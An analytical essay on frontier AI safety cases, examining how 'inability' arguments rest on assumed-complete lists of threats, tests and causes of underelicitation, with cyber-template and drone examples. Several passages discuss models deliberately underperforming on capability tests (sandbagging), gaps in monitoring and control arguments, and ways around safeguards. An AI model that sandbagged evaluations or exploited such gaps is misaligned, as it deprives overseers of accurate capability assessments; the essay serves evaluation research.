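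Testers can also compare a model with others in its family. Balesni and colleagues suggest testing models at regular intervals of general capability, so that an unexpected drop or plateau stands out. If successive models score 4%, 9%, 15% and 22% on a hacking test, and the next and generally more capable one scores 6%, the testers should suspect that the test is faulty or that the model is deliberately underperforming. This assumes that the skill grows fairly smoothly and that the models are otherwise comparable. The comparison also can't reveal a shortfall that all the models share. For example, the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded every model's private reasoning, so comparing models would not have exposed the problem.

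A safety margin allows for whatever the testers missed by triggering precautions below the capability level that the developer considers dangerous. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's rules from 2023, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and the threshold as reached if the model passed at least half of the tasks. A rule like this triggers precautions well before a model becomes reliable. However, a model that succeeded 1% of the time on every task would not reach the threshold, even though that rate might be enough for a user with 300 tries and a way to recognise success.

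Whether a margin is wide enough depends on how much a better configuration could raise the score. Suppose a score of 50% on some set of tasks would be dangerous. A change of settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Tripling would take a model that scores 5% to 15%, and even the largest ratio in the Astra table, from 17.5% to 98.0%, would take it only to 28%. But tripling would take a model that scores 20% to 60%, past the danger level. These ratios come from puzzle games and may not hold for hacking, but the same test failure clearly supports a much stronger conclusion about the weaker model.

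The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that helped write *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, thinks that an inability argument based on tests is good for systems whose capabilities are low enough. It becomes less confident as scores approach the threshold, because three doubts start to matter: whether the tests represent the real danger, whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the model is sandbagging. That seems right, because the judgments on all three can be somewhat wrong without changing the decision when a model is far below the threshold, but near it a modest error in any one could change the decision.

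A score of zero doesn't show how far below the threshold a model is. Suppose a model must complete five steps to finish a task and has a 30% chance of completing each one. Its success rate is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, and 300 trials have a 48% chance of producing no successes. If better tools raise the rate for each step to 60%, the overall rate becomes 0.6⁵, or about 7.8%, which is 32 times as high. Balesni and colleagues mention breaking a task into smaller steps as a way to estimate success rates when the model always fails the whole task. Results for each step also distinguish a model that fails every step from one that completes most of them but never finishes.

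The margin by which a model fails a test can also disappear quickly in the next model. Transformer gives the example of Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. Failure by a wide margin is therefore weak evidence that a model's successor will also fail, so the developer has to run the tests again.

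## Where an inability argument assumes that a list is complete

When a model fails a hacking test, the result covers only one set of tasks, even if the testers did everything right. The developer wants to draw a broader conclusion, for example that releasing the model creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Most of the steps from the test result to that conclusion split a claim into cases. The developer lists the kinds of attack, the tasks that stand in for them and the ways a test can mislead, deals with each item, and concludes that the broader claim holds. This inference brings the closed-world assumption into the assurance case, because it treats any case missing from the list as nonexistent.

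For such a step, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, require evidence that the list is complete and that the claim carries over from the items to the whole. The completeness claim has the same form as the one about the drone's two routes. If L₁ to Lₙ are the listed ways in which harm could come about, it is:

harm → L₁ ∨ L₂ ∨ … ∨ Lₙ

Authors often leave out the claim that the list is complete. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) often omits side-claims to keep its outlines short, but notes that a real case would have to state and justify them. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) instead adds at least one explicit completeness claim to every argument strategy in its method for arguing that cars are secure against hackers.

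### The six premises of an inability argument

Clymer and colleagues' standard inability argument has six premises. A red team is a group that looks for ways to misuse or break a system.

1. A red team has identified strategies that users or the AI system could use to cause unacceptable outcomes if nobody restricted the system.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system that fails them cannot carry out those strategies.
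3. The system fails the tasks even after fine-tuning.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the system's ability to do the tasks.
5. The system will go on failing the tasks as it learns, or as people modify it, during deployment.
6. The red team is "sufficiently competitive" with users and the AI system at identifying strategies.

Premises 5 and 6 are completeness claims. Premise 5 covers every configuration the system might take while in use. Premise 6 is that the list of strategies is complete, since premise 1 establishes only that the list exists.

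Premises 2 and 4 each contain a less obvious completeness claim. In one of Clymer and colleagues' examples, the strategy is to break into a company's servers through the network, and the proxy task is to find weaknesses in how the servers check identities. A system that fails this task might still get in by tricking an employee into revealing a password, so premise 2 holds only if the tasks cover every way to carry out the strategy. Premise 4 similarly assumes that no ability remains hidden after fine-tuning. Only premises 1 and 3 are plain reports of what the developer did and found.

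Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams "will inevitably miss threat vectors", so premise 6 doesn't require a complete list. It allows the red team to miss a strategy as long as users and the AI system are unlikely to find it either. This standard is easier to meet, but still difficult. Twenty people working full-time for three months put in about 10,000 hours. If a million users each spend one hour looking for a way to misuse the system, they put in 100 times as much. Most of them will be less skilled than the red team, but only one has to succeed and tell the others.

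A developer that can't show its red team is good enough can instead show a margin of safety wide enough to cover strategies the red team missed, or it can watch for improvements in the software people build around models and withdraw the system if it becomes dangerous. Withdrawal works only if nobody else has a copy, but an inability argument has to hold even for published systems, so a developer that relies on withdrawal is already making part of a control argument.

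### The lists in the cyber template

The template by Goemans and colleagues contains more of these lists and labels them. In its diagram, C stands for a claim, A for an argument, E for evidence and D for a defeater. The first digit gives the level, and an x after the dot marks a side-claim. The main claim, C1.1, is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.

| Side-claim | What the developer must have covered | Support |
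|---|---|---|
| C1.X | All major risk domains, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons | Assessments by third parties, including governments; standard hazard analyses |
| C2.x | All kinds of cyberattack | Logic |
| C3.x | All risk models that matter, each combining an attacker, a method and a target | Risk modelling by recognised third parties, or outside validation |
| C4.x | Everything the proxy tasks must test to rule out a risk model | Further argument, from C5.1 and C5.2 |
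| C5.x | All relevant aspects of the proxy tasks | None; an assumption |
| C6.x | All the test setups that the risk model calls for | Expert input |
| C7.x | All the ability that testers should have brought out | Further argument, from C8.1 and C8.2 |
| C8.x | All key sources of underelicitation | None; an assumption |

C4.x and C7.x look better supported than they are, because the further arguments for them depend on C5.x and C8.x. Four of the eight side-claims therefore rest at least partly on an assumption that has no evidence. Goemans and colleagues offer the template as a proof of concept and warn that some of its claims could be false.

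An unsupported side-claim is still better than a missing one. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that software for writing assurance cases should attach a "something missing here" side-claim to any step that isn't yet valid, as a reminder that the step is unfinished. C5.x and C8.x could serve the same purpose if developers who fill in the template treat them as unfinished work.

C1.X covers both of Bloomfield and Rushby's conditions. The developer must have identified every major risk domain, and the combined risk must be acceptable. The second condition can fail even if the list is complete. Suppose the highest acceptable chance of a catastrophe is 1%, and four independent domains each carry a 0.4% chance. Each is acceptable alone, but together they carry a chance of about 1.6%.

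Goemans and colleagues don't expect developers to test every risk model (C3.x). They describe seven tiers of attacker, from a novice without technical skills to a well-resourced state. They mention three methods (exploiting weaknesses in software, sending deceptive messages tailored to the victim, and writing malicious programs) and three classes of target. This makes 63 combinations, and the methods are only examples. Developers should therefore test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least sophisticated capabilities. If an AI model can't help with these, Goemans and colleagues think it is unlikely to be a serious concern for the others.

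This shortcut would make a complete list unnecessary if a model that fails at easy attacks always failed at hard ones too. But what is easy for people may not be easy for machines. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers decades before they could recognise a cat. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) records a similar doubt about another inability argument: comparing an AI system's abilities with human ones may understate the risk, because the system might use strategies with no human counterpart. The shortcut is a reasonable way to choose what to test first, but using it in place of a complete list requires evidence that difficulty for people predicts difficulty for the model.

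The side-claims also don't cover a gap in the definition of "uplift", so a reviewer who checked only them would probably miss it. C2.1, the claim about known kinds of attack, is that the system would not uplift attackers, and the template defines uplift as raising an attacker to the level of a higher tier. Suppose a model lets a junior hacker launch a thousand attacks a week instead of one, all at the same level of skill. By this definition the model has given no uplift, so C2.1 can be true while the harm multiplies. The model also can't uplift a well-resourced state, because there is no higher tier. In their conclusion, Goemans and colleagues call for a broader framework that includes the scale and frequency of attacks, and perhaps AI systems that attack on their own.

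### What experts can add

Three of the side-claims, C1.X, C3.x and C6.x, depend on experts or third parties. If an expert can't think of another risk model, that is some evidence that there isn't one, but this is still closed-world reasoning, with a list that draws on more knowledge.

Comparing two independent lists can give a rough estimate of how many items both missed. Suppose team A finds 20 risk models, team B independently finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. Together they have found 23. Team B found 12 of team A's 20, or 60%. If team B's 15 are also 60% of all risk models, there are about 25 in total, so both teams missed about two. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

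The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to overlook the same things, as they probably will if they have read the same papers. Goemans and colleagues note in defeater D3.1 that national security concerns may keep methods of attack out of the public record, so every outside team might miss them. They suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities.

Clymer and colleagues recommend having third-party experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, which the regulator would consider alongside the developer's safety case. They recommend this because safety arguments often omit important threats, and the people evaluating an argument may not notice what is missing. They cite Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft and raised a similar concern about safety cases. A risk case is especially useful for testing claims that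 a list is complete, because one important omission is enough to refute such a claim.

### A branch for attacks nobody can list

The template handles one kind of incompleteness differently by separating conventional cyberattacks, which use well-understood techniques that people have already observed, from novel ones, which would use AI in ways that nobody knows yet. Developers can list conventional attacks and test for them, but they can't design a test for an attack that nobody has thought of.

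Goemans and colleagues treat "conventional" and "novel" as opposites, and conclude that C2.x, the claim that the two cover every attack, is true by logic alone. This is correct if "novel" just means "not conventional", but any list can be completed this way. The drone company could complete its list by adding "all other routes" to the tracker and the beacon, without learning anything new about drones. All the uncertainty about unlisted routes would then be in the third item. Dividing attacks into conventional and novel likewise moves the uncertainty into C2.2, the claim about novel attacks, where it is at least visible.

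However, the template's definitions of conventional and novel attacks leave a gap. A technique that researchers have described in detail but no attacker has used isn't conventional, because nobody has observed an attack with it, and it isn't novel, because the method is known. A developer could close this gap by defining a novel attack as any attack that isn't conventional, but its evidence for C2.2 would then have to cover such techniques too.

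That evidence consists of preparations for responding to new attacks, and doesn't include any test of the model:

- Monitoring (E2.1). The developer watches how people use the system and follows new threats generally, for example by exchanging information with other organisations.
- A revision protocol (E2.2). If monitoring turns up a new risk, the developer updates the safety case to check whether the system is still acceptable.
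- An emergency protocol (E2.3). If the safety case is failing, the developer can quickly take the system offline.

This is open-world reasoning, because the developer treats the possibility of novel attacks as an open question and prepares in case they happen. But monitoring and a shutdown plan can't show that C2.2, the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks", is true. At best, they show that the developer would notice a novel attack and respond before it did too much damage.

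*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) develops the argument this way, with figures invented for illustration. Its claims are that the developer detects a novel type of attack and takes the system offline within seven days, and that such an attack does no more than $1 billion of damage in that time. The seven-day limit depends on three further claims: that monitoring detects all novel attacks within one day, that the developer then revises the safety case in time, and that the system goes offline within one day of the main safety claim becoming false. A side-claim is that these activities follow one another without delay. Without it, each activity could meet its own deadline while the whole response took longer than seven days.

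Quantifying the response makes the argument much easier to check and some of its problems obvious. "Monitoring detects all novel attacks" is itself a completeness claim. A developer who relies on it will treat a week without alerts as a week without attacks, which is the closed-world assumption again. Barrett and colleagues think the doubt about detection would quite likely remain, because attackers try to hide and some have exploited weaknesses for long periods before anyone noticed.

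The evidence for the $1 billion limit is that no past novel attack caused more damage than that in the seven days after its detection. This leaves out damage done before detection. It also assumes that future attacks will resemble past ones, but this part of the argument is meant to cover attacks that may not resemble anything known.

Goemans and colleagues record two defeaters for C2.2. A novel attack may cause harm before monitoring detects it and the developer responds, especially if others are running copies of an open-source model (D2.1). Developers also have strong incentives not to shut down or withdraw a product (D2.2). Barrett and colleagues had 50 instances of a small language model, playing various experts, estimate how likely each defeater was to hold. The estimates averaged 71% for D2.1 and 67% for D2.2. They are weak evidence because they come from one model that knew little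 about any particular developer.

The second defeater deserves more attention than it gets in the template. Goemans and colleagues leave the remedies to a full safety case. Suppose a model earns its developer $50 million a day, and the monitoring team is 30% sure that it has seen a new type of attack. If the emergency protocol requires certainty, the model will probably stay online. A protocol that only describes how to turn the model off would be weaker evidence for C2.2 than one that also specifies what evidence triggers a shutdown and gives the decision to someone whose pay doesn't depend on sales.

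This part of the template helps support an inability argument but isn't one itself, because it depends on what the developer does after release.

### If one assumption is false

C8.x is at the bottom of the template and has no evidence behind it. It is the claim that a model can score below its ability for only two main reasons, prosaic underelicitation and sandbagging. In the notation used above:

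underelicitation → prosaic underelicitation ∨ sandbagging

The developer argues that neither occurred (C8.1 and C8.2) and concludes that the test brought out the model's abilities (C7.x).

The template defines prosaic underelicitation as effort that falls short of what the attacker in the risk model could reasonably be foreseen to achieve. Suppose a model solves 12 of 40 hacking tasks, below the threshold of 20, which is the number a junior professional would solve. The testers used every method that anyone could have foreseen, so there was no prosaic underelicitation, and the model did not sandbag. C8.1 and C8.2 are therefore both true. Six months after release, somebody publishes an unexpected way of organising a model's memory, and the same model now solves 26 tasks. The test missed an ability that attackers can now use, so C8.x is false. Such surprises are plausible, given how much changing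 the harness has raised scores on other tests.

The loss of support then spreads upwards:

1. C7.x, that the testers brought out the model's abilities, no longer follows from C8.1 and C8.2.
2. C6.1, about what the model can do in this test setup, rested on its score together with C7.x.
3. C4.1, that the model is below the threshold for finding weaknesses in software, rested on C6.1.
4. C3.1, that the model would not raise an amateur to the level of a junior professional in attacks on critical infrastructure, rested on C4.1.
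5. C2.1, that the model would not uplift attackers who use conventional methods, rested on C3.1 and the other risk models.
6. C1.1, that the cyber risk is acceptable, rested on C2.1.
7. The overall claim that the system is safe enough to deploy rested on C1.1.

One false assumption thus removes the support for seven claims. The recorded score, C7.1, is still correct, since the model really did solve 12 tasks on the day of the test. The claims about novel attacks and the quality of the test tasks are also unaffected. Losing support doesn't make a claim false, and C3.1 might still be true if the new method is too difficult for amateurs. But the developer no longer has an argument for it. (How much a smaller doubt about C8.x should weaken the claims above it depends on formal rules for combining doubts.)

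Limiting C7.x to foreseeable methods would keep it true, but it would no longer give enough support to the claims above it. A developer might defend the limit by arguing that C7.x requires testers to bring out abilities only to the extent that the risk model demands, which may include only foreseeable methods. But C2.1 covers "any realistic setting", and after publication an attacker who uses the new method is realistic.

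A better repair would use the monitoring and revision protocol already in the template. These could catch the new memory method, but in the diagram they support only the claim about novel attacks. A break-in by an amateur using familiar techniques is a conventional attack, even if a new method made the model good at helping with it. Goemans and colleagues suggest that evaluators continuously watch public leaderboards for better ways to use models. If a large enough improvement on a leaderboard also triggered a revision of C2.1, the developer would not have to assume that the list of causes in C8.x is complete. The developer would still have to notice the improvement in time, and users might keep the best methods to themselves.

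### The core challenge and a forecast

Goemans and colleagues conclude by asking whether developers have identified all relevant risk models, and how many test setups are enough. They call this uncertainty "perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases". They think it is hard to resolve because nobody understands well how these systems work internally, and people can use them for an enormous range of purposes. They suggest research on how to combine several inadequate sources of evidence into adequate evidence, and on how to update a safety assessment as new evidence arrives.

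Combining evidence helps most when the sources have different weaknesses. A red team may miss an attack that users later report, and an outside team may know a method the developer has never seen. But if ten hacking tests all use the same poor harness, they share a weakness, and an eleventh test with that harness would do little to remove it.

Buhl and colleagues predicted in 2024 that early safety cases would rely mainly on inability arguments, but that later ones were unlikely to. They reasoned that if AI systems keep improving, the systems will eventually cross the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the claim that they can't do something dangerous will be false however carefully the developer argues for it. This reasoning doesn't depend on the lists being incomplete. Clymer and colleagues expect the same, since an AI system that could do half of all mental work would probably have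 some of the dangerous capabilities.

In early 2025, Barrett and colleagues still thought an inability argument might be adequate for the frontier systems of the time. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, from August 2026, contains a worked safety case that fits the forecast. The case builds on an earlier inability case from Google DeepMind but relies heavily on control measures and other safeguards. Many of the defeaters it lists would defeat an inability argument on its own but are less serious with safeguards in place. This is one example, and it shows what safety researchers now consider sensible rather than what companies do.

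Buhl and colleagues also warned that the alternatives to inability arguments had no well-established methods, and that developers would come to depend on these alternatives just as the stakes rose. The alternatives need lists too. A control argument depends on a list of ways around the safeguards, and the red team may miss one that works.

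## How an assurance case records unresolved doubts

An author who suspects that a list has gaps needs a place in the assurance case to record that suspicion and a rule for how it affects the claims that depend on the list. Assurance 2.0, the method that Bloomfield and Rushby have been developing since 2020, provides both. It is strict about doubts that somebody has raised but much more lenient about unraised doubts, which are often the ones that matter for an inability claim.

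### Indefeasible confidence and three assessments

*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) requires the justification for deploying a system to be indefeasible. This means that the people making the case have considered and answered all reasonable doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. Developers and reviewers can also use this standard to decide when to stop looking for doubts.

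This standard is demanding, but it requires only confidence that no such doubt remains, and that confidence can be mistaken. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that nobody can know whether an analysis has found every hazard, so a case that deals with hazards one by one amounts only to the claim that "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe".

In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) give rules for assessing each claim as true, false or unsupported. Their software tool, Clarissa/ASCE, works up from the bottom of the argument.

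| Part of the case | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Claim with nothing beneath it | Unsupported |
| Assumption, marked as such and justified | True |
| Claim about what a piece of evidence contains | True if the evidence is attached, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim that rests on other claims | True if those claims and the side-claim are all true, otherwise unsupported |
| Defeater accepted as a residual doubt, with a justification | False |
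| Claim with a defeater attached | Unsupported if the defeater is true or unsupported; unaffected if the defeater is false |

A defeater can also point to an argument step, and it then affects the claim directly above that step.

"False" does not travel up the argument. Suppose the company argues that its drone cannot follow anyone because no tracking software is connected to it, and an inspector then finds some. The premise is false, but the conclusion may still be true, perhaps because the camera is broken. The conclusion therefore becomes unsupported. (In May 2024 the tool did not yet implement reasoning with "false", so part of this scheme existed only on paper.)

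### A drone argument with a gap in it

The drone company's argument, written out in this form, has four claims:

- Top claim: the drone cannot follow a walker.
- Tracker claim: there is no tracking software on the drone or anything connected to it.
- Beacon claim: nothing connected to the drone receives a beacon's position.
- Side-claim: every way of following a walker needs tracking software or a beacon.

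The company attaches inspection reports for the tracker and beacon claims. An attached report makes it true that inspectors looked and found nothing, but somebody still has to judge whether this shows that there was nothing to find. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest using a confirmation measure, such as this one from the statistician I. J. Good:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)]

The method compares how probable the evidence E is if the claim C is true with how probable it is if C is false. Suppose the inspectors would find no tracker 99% of the time if there were none, and 5% of the time if there were one. The ratio is about 20, which is strong support. If nobody on the 200 test flights tried to make the drone follow anyone, the ratio for those flights is about 1 and its logarithm about 0, so they don't support the top claim. As Barrett and colleagues note, the method sets no threshold for how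 strong the support has to be, so that is a matter of judgment.

If the reports are convincing and the tracker and beacon claims are both true, the top claim depends on what people do with the side-claim.

| What happens | Defeater | Side-claim | Top claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company leaves the side-claim bare | None | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The company marks the side-claim as an assumption | None | True | True |
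| A reviewer attaches the defeater "the list of routes has gaps" | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The reviewer backs up the defeater with a third route | True | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Or: the company refutes the defeater | False | True | True |
| Or: the company accepts the defeater as a residual doubt | False | True | True |

The reviewer can reopen the case by raising a doubt without evidence, and the company has to respond. The third route might be through the walker's phone account. A stalker who has the password could read the phone's position from a website and have a laptop pass it to the drone's autopilot, without tracking software or a beacon. The company must then change the drone or add a claim about phones to the argument. After that, it can mark the defeater as addressed and keep it as a comment.

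The last two rows are more worrying, because accepting a doubt has the same effect on the top claim as refuting it. The top claim is "true" whether a company has shown that there are no other routes or has accepted that there might be. The difference is recorded beside the defeater, so a reader who looks only at the top claim won't see it.

### When nobody objects

In this method, a claim with nothing beneath it stays unsupported, in keeping with the open-world assumption. But the tool treats every argument step as sound until someone attaches a defeater to it. This applies the closed-world assumption to objections, since the tool treats the absence of a recorded objection as meaning that no valid one exists.

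The difference is easy to see when Bloomfield and colleagues translate a case into a logic program. Without a defeater, the drone argument becomes:

`top :- tracker_claim, beacon_claim, side_claim.`

With a defeater attached to the step, it becomes:

`top :- tracker_claim, beacon_claim, side_claim, -defeater.`

The minus sign is strong negation, so the program must prove that the defeater is false before it can conclude the top claim. This is suitably strict for a recorded doubt, but an unrecorded doubt doesn't appear in the rule, so the program doesn't have to disprove it.

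Suppose twelve hostile reviewers spend a month on one copy of the drone case, and the company refutes all 40 of their objections. Nobody outside the company has read a second copy. The tool gives both copies the same assessment because neither has an unresolved defeater.

Bloomfield and colleagues considered having reviewers tick a box for each step they find sound, but preferred defeaters because reviewers can use them to explain what is wrong with a step. That is a good reason to have defeaters, but it doesn't justify treating an unreviewed step as sound. The software could attach a doubt labelled "nobody has reviewed this step" to every new step, and the existing rules would then keep the case open until somebody dealt with it. In a case with 200 steps, tired reviewers would probably start dismissing these doubts in bulk, so it might be better to attach them only where a step depends on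 a list being complete.

The tool is only part of the method. Developers are also supposed to justify each step in writing and search hard for defeaters, and evaluators are supposed to check the justifications. But anyone who sees only the tool's output should read "true" as "true unless someone objects".

This also affects whether a finished case should show the objections its authors have refuted. Bloomfield and colleagues let the tool keep or hide them, and quote their colleague Shankar's view that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". For an inability claim, it seems better to show them, because they're the best evidence a reader has that anyone looked for reasons to doubt the claim.

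### Finding gaps by machine

In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) automate part of the search for gaps using s(CASP), a solver for logic programs with both default and strong negation. Their example is an assurance case for the claim that ArduCopter, a drone with an open-source autopilot, can carry out surveillance missions safely and securely.

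The author first breaks each statement into objects, properties and environments. In "ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment", the object is the software, the property is fitness for purpose, and the environment is the intended one. A plug-in then translates evidence into facts, arguments into rules, and the top claim into a query for the solver. If the solver can't prove the top claim, the author can run the negated query to get an explanation that lists the unresolved defeaters.

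The author can also write rules about what a good case contains. A consistency rule might forbid calling the same thing both safe and hazardous. One adequacy rule for ArduCopter says that a claim to have met the testing requirements of DO-178C, the aviation guidelines, needs three things: tests that cover the requirements, passes on those tests, and adequate coverage of the code's structure. A completeness rule checks that everything of a certain type has a certain property. Murugesan and colleagues used this one:

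`assessment(X), not process_complete(X)`

It asks for any assessment X that the case does not show to be finished. In their example the solver returned the security assessment.

Default negation is useful here because a missing entry counts against the case. If nobody has recorded that the security assessment is finished, the solver reports a gap, even though the assessment may in fact be finished. The drone company could write a similar rule for its routes:

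`route(X), not blocked(X)`

With the tracker and the beacon on the list and evidence that both routes are blocked, the solver finds no gap. If someone adds the phone, the solver reports a gap at once. But it can't suggest the phone, because it only checks objects the authors have defined. "Complete" in this sense means the case deals with everything on the list.

Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate assurance cases for aircraft and nuclear reactors. The feedback is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many gaps the solver finds that a careful reader would miss.

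Other tools represent an assurance case as an ontology, a formal description of types of things and the relations between them. OntoGSN, for example, expresses GSN diagrams in OWL, the standard web ontology language. OWL uses the open-world assumption. Suppose the ontology states that every claim has at least one piece of evidence, but none is recorded for the beacon claim. Under this assumption, an OWL reasoner infers that the beacon claim has some evidence that nobody has named yet, instead of reporting the error a person would expect.

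To find missing evidence, the author has to ask a closed-world question about the record. This is usually done with a query in SPARQL, a language for searching such data, that returns every claim with no evidence on file, or with a separate validation rule that requires at least one item of evidence for each claim. An ontology tool and s(CASP) therefore detect missing evidence in much the same way, by treating the record as complete.

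The closed-world assumption is justified here because the company keeps the evidence file itself and hasn't offered any evidence that isn't in it. The same isn't true of routes, so a good tool would let an author treat the evidence file as complete while leaving the list of routes open to additions.

### Counting the doubts removed

In another approach, now known as eliminative argumentation, the case writer lists reasons to doubt a claim and then uses evidence to remove them. Confidence in the claim grows as doubts are removed. The idea comes from Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that people establish a theory by ruling out the reasons it might be false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) apply it to assurance cases in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*.

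Goodenough and colleagues sort doubts, or "defeaters", by what they attack. For the drone, a rebutting defeater attacks the claim ("a customer has filmed the drone following someone"). An undermining defeater attacks the evidence ("the inspectors examined a different model"). An undercutting defeater attacks the inference ("there are routes that need neither a tracker nor a beacon"). If an undercutting defeater is right, the claim may still be true, but the argument no longer supports it.

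If the author has listed n doubts and removed i of them, the score is i/n. Goodenough and colleagues call this a Baconian probability, although it isn't a probability in the usual sense. A score of 2/4 does not equal 1/2, because 2/4 leaves two doubts instead of one. A score of 0/4 means the author has not removed any doubts yet. It doesn't measure how likely the claim is to be false.

Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a program made of four blocks of code. They define an egregious error as one that makes the program fail whenever the block containing it runs. One successful test runs three of the blocks, which removes three of the four doubts of the form "there is an egregious error in this block". If each block has a one in a thousand chance of such an error, the test raises the probability that the program has none only from 99.6% to 99.9%, while the score, which counts the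 doubts removed, goes from 0/4 to 3/4. They prefer the score because it shows what the test contributed.

The score has that advantage, but it depends heavily on how the author lists the doubts. The same program has two possible paths through its blocks, and the same test covers one of them, so an author who lists doubts by path instead of by block gets 1/2 for the same evidence. Goodenough and colleagues give this example themselves and conclude that nobody should use the scores to compare different arguments.

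For an inability claim, the larger problem is doubts missing from the list. Suppose the drone company lists ten doubts and removes eight, so its score is 8/10. The score doesn't reflect any doubt the company hasn't listed. If the company then searches harder, finds ten more doubts and removes six of them, its score becomes 14/20. It has learnt more about the drone, but the proportion has fallen from 80% to 70%. A company that stops after listing five easy doubts and removes them all gets 5/5, which Goodenough and colleagues call "total (Baconian) confidence".

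The score also counts every doubt equally. The eight doubts the company removed might concern dates and serial numbers, while the remaining two are that nobody searched the laptop and that there may be other routes. Goodenough and colleagues recognise this and say they are studying how to weight doubts by likelihood or importance. They also accept that no list of doubts is complete, and think the best anyone can do is find as many as is reasonable and practicable.

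The order in which reviewers find doubts can give some evidence of whether more remain. Suppose three reviewers with different backgrounds each spend a week reading the case, one after another. If they find seven, three and no new doubts, an eleventh is less likely to turn up than if they find three, three and four. Both searches produce ten doubts and could end with the same score, so the assurance case should record how many new doubts each reviewer found, in order, as well as the total.

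Sources also disagree about what removing a doubt achieves. For Goodenough and colleagues, it increases confidence in the claim. In Assurance 2.0, a refuted defeater leaves the claim as it would have been if nobody had raised the doubt. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether confidence should rise or merely return to its earlier level. Both answers seem right in different circumstances. If a reviewer already had the doubt, removing it should make her more confident than before. If it had never occurred to her, hearing it together with its refutation may only return her to her earlier level of confidence, though she also learns that someone was looking for reasons to doubt the claim.

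### Exact defeaters

An ordinary defeater is a doubt about a claim that need not contradict it, so it can at most leave the claim unsupported. Bloomfield and colleagues add exact defeaters, each of which is the negation of the claim it targets. The claim is false if its exact defeater is true, true if the defeater is false, and unsupported if the defeater is unsupported.

An exact defeater lets an assurance case distinguish a proven capability from an open question. Suppose a customer films the drone following a walker for five minutes, within the stated configurations and budget. If a reviewer attaches the film as an ordinary defeater, the claim that the drone cannot follow anyone becomes unsupported, as though the question were still open. If the reviewer instead attaches the exact defeater "the drone can follow a walker", with the film as evidence, the claim correctly becomes false.

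Exact defeaters also allow eliminative arguments in Assurance 2.0. In Bloomfield and colleagues' example, an electrician wants to show that a new light works. The exact defeater is that the light is faulty, and the electrician rules out every possible cause: a bad bulb, switch or wiring. For the drone, the exact defeater would be that it can follow a walker, and the company would rule out the tracker and then the beacon.

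This still requires a complete list of routes, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the inference is invalid without one. Their rules are appropriately cautious, since they never pass "false" up through such a step. Refuting both routes would leave the claim "the drone can follow a walker" unsupported rather than false.

Reversing the argument can still help people think. A team trying to show that the drone can follow someone will probably find more ways it could do so than a team trying to show that it can't.

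### Searching for the doubt that nobody has raised

Since a missing objection counts in a case's favour, a lot depends on how hard people look for objections. Bloomfield and colleagues leave systematic search for a separate report. Barrett and colleagues propose one in stages, for safety cases about frontier AI:

1. The developer puts together a team with varied expertise.
2. The team attacks its own argument in regular sessions. One exercise is to imagine that the safety case has failed and ask what the most likely reason would be.
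3. The developer appoints challengers from elsewhere in the organisation.
4. Outsiders, such as testing organisations, government agencies or independent researchers, do the same.

The developer revises the case after each round of criticism. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, in which the defence and the prosecution are both biased and their biases partly cancel out. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system, in which the reviewers discovered a risk of accidental missile launch. Someone involved said they found it partly because they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

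A contest of this kind doesn't help when both sides are missing the same fact. If neither the company nor its critics know that phones can share their location, arguing about the drone for a month won't reveal the phone route. That is a reason to choose critics with unusual knowledge, such as someone who works with victims of stalking, over another drone engineer.

Barrett and colleagues also provide a checklist of defeaters for the cyber misuse case, covering fallacies, uncertainty about the future, incompleteness and cognitive biases. Some of its questions lead to something a reviewer can inspect. In the example for the question about invalid arguments, a team adds explicit completeness claims to its argument. In another example, a team counters the habit of considering only familiar dangers by including at least one threat that nobody discusses in the literature.

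Other questions on the checklist are too easy to answer. One is whether the developer has acknowledged that some risks are inherently unpredictable. Any developer can say yes without having learnt anything about its model. The accompanying example is better because it involves a formal plan to monitor for unforeseen risks, and a reviewer can at least check whether that plan exists. The checklist is useful for catching common oversights, but it can be incomplete too, so a team that treats completing it as proof that nothing is missing makes the closed-world assumption again.

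### Accepting the doubts that remain

Some doubts will survive any search. Bloomfield and Rushby allow authors to accept such a doubt if its risk, meaning its likelihood multiplied by its cost, is low enough, and they want this to be a conscious decision recorded in the case. They distinguish these levels:

- Significant: the doubt alone exceeds the threshold for concern. It can't be a residual doubt, and the authors have to remove it or reduce its risk.
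- Minor: the doubt alone is below the threshold, but many like it might exceed it together. Ten might be acceptable and 100 not.
- Negligible: even all the doubts of this kind together are below the threshold.

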